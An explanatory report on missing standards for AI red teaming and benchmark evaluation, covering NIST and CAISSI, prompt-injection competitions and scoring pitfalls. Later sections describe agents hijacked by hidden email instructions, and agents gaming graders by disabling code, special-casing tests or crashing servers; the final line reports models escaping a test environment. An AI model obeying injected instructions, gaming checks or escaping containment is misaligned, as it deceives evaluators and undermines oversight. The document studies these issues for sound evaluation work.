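# Gaps in Standards for AI Red Teaming and Evaluation, and Who Should Close Them

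## What technical standards are and what a national standards body does

Technical standards are published documents that set common rules, methods or definitions. They let a bolt from one factory fit a nut from another, and two laboratories get the same result from the same blood sample. Standards for testing artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and have large gaps, although companies, governments and buyers already make decisions based on test results.

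Suppose two teams use the same 100 tasks to test how well an AI model finds flaws in software. One team gives the model a single try at each task. The other gives it ten and counts the task as solved if any try works. If every try has an independent one-in-five chance of success, the first team will report about 20 per cent and the second about 89 per cent, because the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰. Neither team has made a mistake, but a reader cannot convert one figure into the other. If a different model always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest, both teams would report 20 per cent. A single-try score of 20 per cent is therefore compatible with any ten-try score from 20 to 89 per cent.

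A standard could have set the procedure, by requiring everyone who reports a score on such a test to allow the same number of tries, or the reporting, by requiring each team to publish how many tries it allowed and the result of each. The second is easier to agree on because each team can keep its own method. It would have been enough in this case, since anyone with the ten results for each task can calculate the single-try score. Neither standard would determine whether the 100 tasks were worth including in the test.

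### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, run in the same way on many models. The two teams therefore used the same tasks but not the same benchmark.

*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or behave harmfully, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. Officials have often used the term more loosely. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, the then US Commerce Secretary (Raimondo, 2023) used "red-team" to mean rigorous testing in general.

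*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Measuring it requires a comparison group that works without the system, so an uplift study resembles a medical trial more than an exam. *Validity* is how well a test measures what its users take it to measure. A test built from textbook software flaws can run without errors and still have little validity as a measure of the danger to a hospital's network.

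The term "AI" has no single agreed definition. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares four official definitions and concludes that no clear line separates AI from other software. Two of the definitions refer to "human-defined objectives", while a third, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also allows implicit ones. The difference matters little when testing a chatbot, but more when deciding which products a testing rule covers.

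### A standard, a guideline, a tool and a law

People use "standard" to mean at least four things. One rule, that evaluators should report how many tries they gave the model, can illustrate each.

A *standard* sets out rules in a document that a recognised body has approved after a consensus process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) includes both conditions in its definition. In its slides, NIST uses that definition to distinguish standards from the voluntary advice that it and other agencies regularly publish. A *voluntary consensus standard* comes from an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

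In a *guideline*, the same rule is advice that one agency gives on its own authority. The agency may ask for comments, but nobody votes. In March, NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee on one such document, the draft NIST AI 800-2, which advises evaluators on how to make automated tests valid, transparent and reproducible. A more recent draft deals with uplift, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. A guideline can appear much sooner than a standard and can be just as good, but the people who are supposed to use it, including those in other countries, have not agreed to it beforehand.

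A *shared tool* can put the rule into practice without any document. If evaluators use the same testing software, and it records the number of tries by default, most of them will report it. Inspect, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and NIST's Dioptra are tools of this kind. A popular tool may make results more comparable than a standard nobody reads, but its maintainers can change a default overnight, and two teams can still run it with different settings.

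A *legal requirement* is compulsory. US federal law has so far not required developers to test advanced models before release. In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show such models to the government early. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly gives no authority to create a mandatory licence. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists mandatory evaluation before release only among the proposals before Congress.

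A rule can move from one of these forms to another. A committee may turn an agency's guideline into a standard, and a legislature may then cite that standard in a statute, which makes a voluntary document binding. But the forms differ in who sets the rule and what happens to someone who ignores it. People arguing about whether AI testing "needs standards" often misunderstand each other because one side means ISO documents and the other means law.

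### Three kinds of national body

NIST is a measurement institute within the US Department of Commerce. Its nearest British counterpart is the National Physical Laboratory. In older fields, much of its work helps laboratories check whether their results agree. For example, NIST sells jars of peanut butter as a reference material. Its chemists analyse a batch and certify how much of various nutrients it contains. A food laboratory then tests a jar using its own method and compares the result with the certificate. If the two differ by more than the stated uncertainty, the laboratory knows that something is wrong with its method.

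Measurement institutes also organise comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object without seeing each other's figures. The spread of the results shows how far to trust any one of them. In accreditation, assessors examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and records to decide whether it is competent to run a particular test. The menu on NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists accreditation, reference materials and calibration among the agency's general services.

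AI testing could have its own reference materials and accreditation, but NIST's ranking of topics suggests that this is some way off. A frozen model with published scores could serve as a reference material, and a team would check its set-up on that model before testing a new one. In the slides, NIST classed terminology and the methods and metrics of testing as urgently needed and ready for standardisation. The topics closest to reference materials and accreditation are test datasets and conformity assessment, which is the formal checking of whether a product or organisation meets a standard. NIST placed both one level lower, among the topics that need more scientific work first.

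The *national member of ISO* is a different institution, and each country has only one. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. The British member is BSI, the British Standards Institution, which works under a royal charter. ANSI accredits the organisations that write standards but does not write them itself. Committees of companies, universities, agencies and others work out the American position at ISO. BSI publishes British standards in its own name. NIST has no national vote at ISO, but its experts take part as members of the American delegation.

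The newest kind of body is the *government AI testing institute*. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an office within NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. These institutes test advanced models themselves, sometimes before release and under agreements with the developers, and publish guidelines based on that experience. They have regular practice in testing the strongest systems, which ISO committees mostly lack.

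According to NIST, its testing centre leads evaluations of American and foreign AI systems and negotiates access with developers, while the older Information Technology Laboratory develops measurement methods and coordinates the government's part in AI standards. So although the centre has "Standards" in its name, it mainly does testing, and the laboratory does most of the standards work. This split makes some sense because testing and committee work call for different people, but lessons from testing reach a standard only if someone passes them on to the people working on standards.

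### Why US agencies prefer standards that others write

Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, US federal agencies must carry out their policies using technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, rather than standards written by the government or its national institute, unless this would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.

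The working rules are in OMB's Circular A-119, which predates the act, so Congress in effect wrote an existing executive policy into statute. The circular's 2016 revision lists the features of a consensus body: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus, meaning general agreement rather than unanimity.

The case for the rule is largely practical. A government that buys to the same specification as everyone else pays less, manufacturers avoid making separate products for the government and the market, and agencies can draw on experts they do not employ. The usual complaint is that committees are slow and that large firms can afford to send more people to them. Both objections are stronger for AI, because a system may be obsolete before the committee votes on how to test it, and the firms with the most expertise make the products the standard would test.

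Under this rule, NIST can study a measurement problem and publish its findings, but a NIST document on AI testing does not become a voluntary consensus standard until another body adopts it. NIST describes its role as doing research before standardisation, contributing expertise while a standard is being written, and helping with adoption afterwards. It contributes to projects such as ISO/IEC 42119, a series on AI testing that includes two parts on red teaming. It has also begun writing "zero drafts", full preliminary texts that it gives to a standards organisation as a starting point.

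An important exception is computer security, where NIST writes Federal Information Processing Standards, which the Secretary of Commerce approves and federal agencies must follow. The encryption standard AES began as one of these in 2001, and ISO adopted the cipher later. So NIST can write a standard before the consensus bodies do when Congress has given it the authority and the technical work is mature. It has no comparable series of binding documents for AI testing. The preference for consensus standards does not help when no suitable one exists, so an agency that wants to know how often a chatbot will fail has to devise its own test or borrow from a guideline.

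### One testing centre, three names

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Earlier that week, the White House had issued an executive order that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". The institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and would provide places to test for known and emerging risks. Raimondo also welcomed the new British institute, which was then also called the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

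The first mission was broad and scientific. In May 2024 the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices and supporting the institutions around it. The obstacles the department named included a lack of standardised metrics for the most advanced models and underdeveloped testing methods. It promised to work with civil society as well as industry and planned an international network of similar institutes.

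President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 his Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gained duties that had no counterpart in the 2024 goals. It was to assess adversaries' AI systems, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The statement also gave the centre the job of helping industry write voluntary standards. When Lutnick said in it that "Innovators will no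 longer be limited by these standards," he had just spoken of censorship and regulations, and he was using "standards" to mean regulation.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interpreted the change of name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The two mission texts largely support this reading, though the testing itself changed less than the rhetoric suggests. Voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations and guidelines all remained part of the mission. The department's stated purpose for them changed most, and this could matter abroad because foreign delegates may examine a draft more closely if it comes from an agency that has announced an aim of dominance.

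The third name followed a change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, but need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. For now "super intelligence" covers exactly what the statutory definition of AI covers. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a separate definition for Congress to consider.

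Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. But a federal guideline on testing "SI systems" may concern a customer-service chatbot. Giella also found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

The mission hardly changed this time. The six duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other change is that the centre now works on standards with "NIST staff", whereas the earlier text named the Information Technology Laboratory.

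The June 2026 order on early access to models had made a more substantial change. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold. NIST is only consulted. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. The order also puts one of the government's most consequential AI tests outside the standards system, because members of a standards committee cannot agree on a method they are not allowed to read.

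## Red teaming: what has no agreed method

Most red teaming is less secret than the National Security Agency's benchmark, but red teamers also have little agreed method to follow. The name comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a "red team" played the Soviet Union so that American planners could test their assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the AI version has narrowed from questioning a whole project to looking for flaws in one model.

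### The choices in a single exercise

Suppose a company wants to red-team an assistant that reads its customers' email. The assistant is an *agent*, an AI system that can take actions such as sending messages or moving files. The company is worried about *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email and the assistant obeys them as if its user had written them.

The company must first decide what the exercise is for. If it wants examples of failure for its engineers to fix, even one is useful. If it wants a number to compare with last year's or a competitor's, the exercise needs a much more careful design. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept that many red teams only want to prove that a failure exists. The problem arises when a company searches for examples and then reports the count as a measurement.

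A red team needs a *threat model*, which describes the goals, knowledge and access of the attacker it wants to imitate. In late 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition on indirect prompt injection with UK AISI, CAISSI and several developers. Attackers could write in only one place, such as one email, but they saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) say these conditions favour attackers more than real ones usually do, and they treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The same agents would probably have looked safer if the organisers had hidden the conversation from attackers.

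There is no agreed way to choose attackers. NIST expected experts to find narrow, targeted harms and members of the public to expose more diffuse ones. Attackers can be models too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained to attack its other models because its existing approaches did not scale. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. It also reports that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the system is strong or that the attackers are unskilled.

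Attackers may get the product as customers see it, a version without its safety filters, or the model's internal parameters. Gray Swan's public contests use guarded versions, while its private ones sometimes give vetted participants unguarded models. Less obvious settings also matter, such as "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Dziemian and colleagues switched it off on most of their models to compare them on equal terms. When they later ran a set of attacks on two versions of one model, Kimi K2, 35 per cent worked on the version without thinking and 30 per cent on the version with it.

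Nobody has settled how long a red team should keep trying. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. A longer contest would presumably have found more, so the count depended partly on how long the contest ran.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final reply on whether, among other things, it kept the attack hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5 per cent because only about half of those attempts also passed the second test. For vaguer harms, defining success becomes a political question. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and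 colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events, asks who gets to define problematic behaviour.

Reporting involves a conflict because publishing an attack helps both other testers and attackers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave UK AISI and CAISI everything. They published the test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but not on any closed model. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) proposed that developers send results and detailed logs of their fixes to a central body, and that who else may see them be debated separately.

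Finally, a finding may not lead to a repair. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is only a performance unless organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix has not caused another.

### Six early exercises and the reviews since

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises. Microsoft had tested Bing Chat, OpenAI had tested GPT-4, DeepMind had tested Gopher, and Anthropic had tested two versions of Claude. In the sixth exercise, participants at a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked models from several companies. The comparison relied on public accounts, so the companies may have done more than those accounts describe.

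The exercises differed at almost every step. Some had one round, while others used early results to decide what to examine next. One looked for risks to national security, but most had broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisers hoped that a broad aim would produce varied attacks, but in at least one exercise testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easiest to break. Experts usually had more time and sometimes had access to models without safeguards, so the choice of team also affected which risks were examined.

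Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to the publication of a full dataset, which contained 38,961 attacks. They thought red teaming was useful, but wrote that presenting it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They also listed questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model the team will attack, what would count as success and who must fix the problems it finds. Much of a reporting standard could start from that list.

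Since then, the targets of red teaming have changed more than the level of agreement on how to do it. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the finding that the field had no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. They added that testers mostly worked in English and neglected the products, users and organisations around a model. By 2026 automated attacks had made success rates easy to produce, and reviewers were asking what those rates meant. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate applies only to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible. They also consider it misleading to use that rate alone to compare different kinds of application, such as a banking chatbot and something else.

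### What a success rate leaves out

More attempts raise an attack's success rate even when the attack and the system stay the same, just as they raised the score on the software-flaw test. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99 per cent after 459.

Some published comparisons have this fault. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new attack method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The study had drawn 392 responses per request for the new method and one for the old. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98 per cent of the time. The team then sent Llama 2, an older Meta model, a set of harmful requests with no attack added, 50 times each, at a setting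 that makes answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge.

Even within one dataset, the success rate depends on what the tester divides by. Participants in the Gray Swan competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts. They also published other measures, which give different impressions of the same two models.

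| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Share of a collection of successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude on the first measure, but less than three times as vulnerable on the second. The models' ranking can also change. Gemini had the worst rate in the competition, but two other models did worse when the researchers reran the collected attacks.

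Errors by the judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases on each. On one system, it correctly labels 76 per cent of successful attacks but also counts 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the other, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent, and the measured rate is 60 per cent. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The requests used in a test can also be unsuitable for its purpose. The team examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from an earlier study and found only one whose answer would clearly break the provider's policy.

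An attack success rate is meaningful only if the report identifies the version and settings of the system, the harmful goals and how the testers chose them, and what the attackers knew and could do. The report must also give the number of attempts at each goal, whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals, who or what judged success, and the judge's error rates for each system. Ideally, it includes the outcome of every attempt.

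### When attempts are not independent

The 63 per cent figure also holds only if every target is equally hard. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time against half the targets and never against the other half. The average success rate per attempt is still 1 per cent, but after a hundred attempts at each target the attacker will have broken only about 43 per cent of them. When targets vary in difficulty, the share broken after repeated attempts is always lower than the formula predicts from the average rate.

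For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), CAISSI staff tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100 per cent, so some tasks evidently resisted repeated attempts. CAISSI recommended reporting each task separately, partly because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email matters much less than getting it to run a malicious program.

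People also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. An attacker's fiftieth attempt may be far better than the first, and a formula based on the early attempts will then predict too few successes. One successful idea can also produce many successful attacks. In the competition, one participant wrote 63 almost identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed word still counted as a new attack.

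This also affects the margins of error. The researchers report a success rate of 4.82 per cent for agents that use software tools, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts. But only 464 people took part in the whole competition, and a few skilled ones disproportionately influenced the results. A different group of participants could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

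Automated attacks are even more repetitive. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two attack programs and one small model. The first program collected 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried new attacks, the version trained on the larger collection did worse. Its worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, compared with 11 for the other version. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, though three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers think the programs had mostly reworded a few tricks. A company that advertises having found and blocked thousands of successful attacks may therefore have fixed only a few weaknesses.

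### NIST's public exercise in 2024

In autumn 2024 NIST tried opening red teaming to the public. Its main partner was Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that builds a community of AI evaluators. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online round followed by one in person.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which included model tests, red teaming and trials with users. Any adult living in the United States could join the online round of red teaming, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts or absurd routes, and a television guide reveal spoilers. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* defined success as getting an application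 to break the red lines set for it. Spoilers were a sensible choice for trying out a method because most people recognise them and nobody has to handle dangerous information.

For the second round, the organisers recruited participants from the 30 highest scorers and took them to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Two teams attacked products from four owners to find weaknesses and to see whether NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guideline on generative AI risks, was useful as a framework for red teaming. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the targets included Meta's Llama model, a generator of video avatars and a security product. In two days the teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Some of Llama's protections failed when testers wrote in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, which supports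 the complaint about testing mainly in English.

The figure of 139 shows that the products had many weaknesses. It cannot show which product was safest, because the products did very different things and the public account does not say how many attempts the teams made. The result about the framework may be more useful to people who write standards. The teams worked with six risk categories and reportedly found that some of those in the NIST guideline were too vague to apply. When a category does not define the limit of acceptable output, two testers can read the same conversation and record different results, and no rule about the number of attempts will prevent that. The full reasoning is hard to check because, as one participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025), the report was never published.

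### Competitions with many attackers

CAISSI has since put more of its effort into competitions that other organisations run. Gray Swan (2025) announced that CAISSI joined UK AISI as a judge in an agent red-teaming challenge in April 2025. In a summary of the results, Gray Swan noted that some models were added late and faced fewer attacks, and that several remained anonymous at their developers' request. An outsider could therefore learn that one model was much weaker than another without being able to identify the weaker model.

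The competition in late 2025 was more open. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and the published results named the 13 models, each of which failed at least once. CAISSI helped design the analysis and received the data, which it planned to use in its own tests and in advice on future contests. CAISSI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests, unlike fixed tests, can keep up with attackers who change their methods.

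In the same data, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude. A shared test built from attacks on weak models could therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, so the report should also include the origin of the attacks.

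The contest has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection AI, lists five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August. In October Gray Swan opened a larger one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Regular contests fill a gap left by standards bodies, but the organisers and their partners set the threat model and the rules for success. They also plan to add new scenarios and models each time. This keeps the contest relevant, but a rate from April cannot be compared directly with one from August unless the organisers reuse some scenarios.

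### Drafts, guides and company proposals

The closest thing to a formal standard for red teaming is ISO/IEC 42119-7, which is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, a document type for subjects not yet ready for a full standard. Its scope covers terms, choosing risks and objectives, planning and running an exercise, and documenting and reporting the findings. In August 2026, the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item. It is supposed to apply to every type of AI system, which will make it hard for the committee to be specific about any of them.

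Part 8 of the same series, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, is narrower. It covers the quality of systems that turn a text prompt into text, and its methods include red teaming. A working group has prepared a draft. BSI says the existing parts of the series give only high-level guidance and leave a gap that industry needs filled. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, is contributing.

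Practitioners have written their own guidelines. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. It covers the model, the application around it, the infrastructure and behaviour in use, which partly answers the complaint that testers look only at models. *Developments Toward Standardizing AI 'Red Teaming'* (2024), a note from the law firm Fenwick, highlights proposals from developers, including Anthropic's account of its manual and automated methods and STAR, a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind. These texts are useful for planning an exercise, but two teams that follow different ones may produce results that do not match.

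### Does a fixed method defeat the purpose?

A red team is valuable because it tries things the developer did not expect. If a standard prescribed the attacks, developers could train their models against the list, and a good score would be little evidence that a model could resist other attacks. In CAISSI's early work, the strongest existing attack against one version of Claude worked 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISSI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the best worked 81 per cent of the time on tasks the red teamers had not used to develop it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

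The usual reply is that a standard can cover the scope, records and reporting while leaving testers free to choose their attacks. Gray Swan's competition shows that this can work. Participants faced the same scenarios and judges, and the platform recorded their attempts, but they could write whatever they liked in the space they controlled. The organisers hid the models' names and varied the order of the models so that participants would not all start with the same target. Participants could still choose where to spend their effort, so Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

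The reply is weaker on scope than its supporters suggest. The competition's rules gave attackers a single turn, so the results don't cover someone who reads the agent's answer and tries again in the same conversation. That limit is reasonable for one contest, but if a standard imposed it on everyone, every tester would miss the same attacks. It seems better to require testers to state their scope than to prescribe one, and to keep a small set of common scenarios for comparison alongside the free search.

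Scoring rules can also distort the search. In the experiment Zorz describes, both attack programs had a check meant to force variety, but it measured differences in wording. One program's developers reported that the program had met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Human teams under pressure to show broad coverage might find similar shortcuts.

Record-keeping interferes least with the attackers, since logging every attempt does not restrict what they try next. It costs money and can expose sensitive material, but missing records are very hard to make up for later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs lacked the detail needed to reanalyse the results.

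## Benchmark tests: running them and analysing the results

Benchmarks depend less on the tester's imagination than red teaming does, because every model gets the same tasks and the same scoring rule. But the tester still makes many choices before publishing a score, and readers never learn about some of them. According to *What makes a good AI benchmark*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, most benchmarks are strongest in design and weakest in implementation.

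### From question set to score

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a language model can answer customers' questions about their policies. It collects 100 policy documents, writes six questions about each and gives the model all 600. The model gets 402 right, so the company reports a score of 67 per cent.

The value of that figure depends first on the claim the company wants to support. "The model can read our policies" is a different claim from "customers will get the right answer", because customers write vaguely, leave out details and ask about things the policy does not mention. The most complete international advice on such tests is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The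 paper advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out.

The company then needs suitable questions. NAAIMES recommends reading a benchmark's questions where possible and avoiding sets that are too easy or too hard, since a test on which every model scores 98 per cent cannot rank them. If nothing suitable exists, someone has to write a new set. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such set, DualChem, which Scale AI wrote for chemistry risks.

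A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. If the company plans to use one fixed prompt, it should test every model with it. If it wants to know the best each model can do, it has to adapt the prompt to each one. NAAIMES accepts either approach, depending on the aim, but advises evaluators who compare models to mark all the answers the same way.

If an evaluator tries 20 versions of the prompt on the same 600 questions and reports the best result, that result will partly reflect luck. NAAIMES describes failing to keep separate questions for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the score. That would leave the insurance company only 120 to 180 questions for the score, and with 150 its margin of error would be twice as wide as with 600.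 The company should also keep all six questions about a policy on the same side of the split, so that it does not tune the prompt on documents it also uses for the final score.

Many of the remaining choices are settings, such as whether the model can search the web and how long it may reason. The company also picks a hosting provider, which can affect the model's capabilities because some providers run a compressed version or accept only shorter inputs. Answers can vary from run to run even when the evaluator sets the model's randomness to zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

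The score depends on the number of tries, as in the software-flaw example, and on the rule for combining them. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try. With five tries, it has a 92 per cent chance of being right at least once but only a 32 per cent chance of being right on most tries. A limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, can also lower the score by cutting the model off before it has finished.

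Then a person, a program or an AI judge has to mark the answers. A program that looks for an exact match will reject "thirty days" if the answer key has "30 days". An AI judge will probably accept both, but it may also accept a fluent wrong answer, so NAAIMES advises checking the judge's marks against human ones on a representative sample.

Finally, the evaluator has to summarise the marks. An average describes typical performance, but an overall mark of 67 per cent could hide near-total failure on travel policies, which would matter to a company that sells mostly travel insurance.

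### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose the insurance company copied 60 of its questions from a public website and the model had memorised all the answers. It got 342 of the other 540 right, or 63 per cent, so the published score is almost four points too high. Adding more questions from the same website would not help. The usual margin of error does not account for this bias because it covers only chance variation.

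Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because developers seldom publish their training data. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISSI's research blog, lists how to determine the overlap between training and test data among the field's open questions. The most direct protection is to keep the questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on hidden data. However, keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

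### Agents that score without doing the task

An agent with internet access can look up the answer during the test, even if the questions are newer than the model. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for CAISSI, call this *solution contamination*. They distinguish it from *grader gaming*, in which the agent satisfies the automatic marker without doing what the task intended. CAISSI built an AI tool to search for both in transcripts from its past tests, which record step by step what an agent wrote and did. People checked each successful case before CAISSI reported it.

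Most of the rates were low. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, agents succeeded by finding a solution online in 0.3 per cent of records. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software, they looked up a later version of the code in 0.1 per cent of records. In another 0.2 per cent, they passed the automatic checks by disabling part of the code or adding special cases for the test. The highest rate was 4.8 per cent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Its tasks require an agent to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, but some agents instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding. These attempts counted as successes because the grader checked only whether the server was down.

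These figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* adds that failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, every model in the analysis tried at least once to guess the secret string that counts as a solution, but none succeeded. Successful cheating on CVE-Bench was concentrated in a few of its 15 tasks, where several models found the loopholes. With so few tasks, one badly built task can raise many models' scores.

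CAISI examined models from 2025 and earlier, and the problem has since become more serious. PYMNTS noted that by the time NIST launched its hidden-data programme, OpenAI models had reportedly escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

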